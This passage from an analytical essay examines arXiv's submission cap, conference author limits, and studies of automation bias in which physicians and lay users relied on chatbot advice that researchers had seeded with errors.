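All these checks take time, which is scarce when AI lets people submit more work. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out better rules and improves its moderation. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

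At best, a submission limit protects the time of people who can detect incompetence, and gives authors a reason to send only their better papers. Because the limit doesn't detect incompetence itself, it also slows down productive researchers whose papers are good. Avasthi (2026) objects that the moderators' capacity, rather than the amount of science people do, now determines how much enters the record each month. She adds that submitters may have only three papers under consideration at once, and that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit.

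Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so these figures show no effect from the limit.

It is too early to call it a failure, though. STOC's new rules required authors to post their papers on arXiv before the conference deadline of 2 November. October's increase was 1,789 papers, and STOC received 1,665. Some of those authors must have posted earlier, or would have posted in October anyway, but the rule could still account for a good part of the increase.

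The limit of two is also easy to avoid. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. An author with five papers for STOC could have posted all five to arXiv in October with the help of two colleagues. And the limit has no effect on anyone who would have submitted only one paper.

Submission limits that count every author on a paper are harder to evade, but conferences that use them have still seen submissions grow. STOC allows at most five papers per author. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time but received slightly more. Fortnow thinks the limit may hurt students whose adviser appears on many papers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from people who have never published at a major conference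 in the field. STOC's committee reports that ICLR submissions still tripled in a year, to 60,000. ICLR's stricter limit for newcomers relies on their lack of a publication record instead of a check of their work, so it will delay some good researchers as well as bad ones.

### Training and prompting readers

Institutions could also teach their staff to check AI output more carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

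| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points and the share of correct first choices by 18. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, it would have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it.

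Training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice, but we can't tell whether it helped, because all 44 had taken the course. Finding out would require a trial that gave the same errors to physicians who hadn't taken it. The study also had no group without AI, so it couldn't test whether the physicians would have done better on their own. As in the film experiments, following the advice may have been sensible, since the researchers had planted the errors.

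Warnings and buttons are cheaper than a 20-hour course. In the Penn State study of conversational chatbots, 477 people each sent one question to what they thought was a new health assistant, which gave them false information. One example was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Besides varying how chatty the assistant was, the researchers compared four ways of encouraging people to check:

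- an icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click before they could continue
- a button that people could click if they wanted to check
- nothing

McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, and that nearly half did so when they had the choice. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which is a problem for firms that rely on a line saying that AI can make mistakes. People who choose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the button. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't separate its effect from that of the optional one. The button also led to a page that did the checking for them, whereas an accountant who doubts a sentence about a client's main customer has to ring the client.

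People don't always check an answer, even when they are free to use any source. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A browser extension recorded which other sites they visited. Some people always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing opinion of chatbots than on the particular answer. People who consulted another AI system tended to get more answers right, while those who used ordinary web search did not. But participants earned 10 pence per answer, right or wrong, so they had less reason to check than most professionals do.

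If checking depends so much on who does it, a hospital or law firm shouldn't leave it to whoever happens to read the document. It could assign particular people to the job, give them enough time, and test them as the researchers tested the physicians, by putting known errors into practice cases and counting how many they catch.
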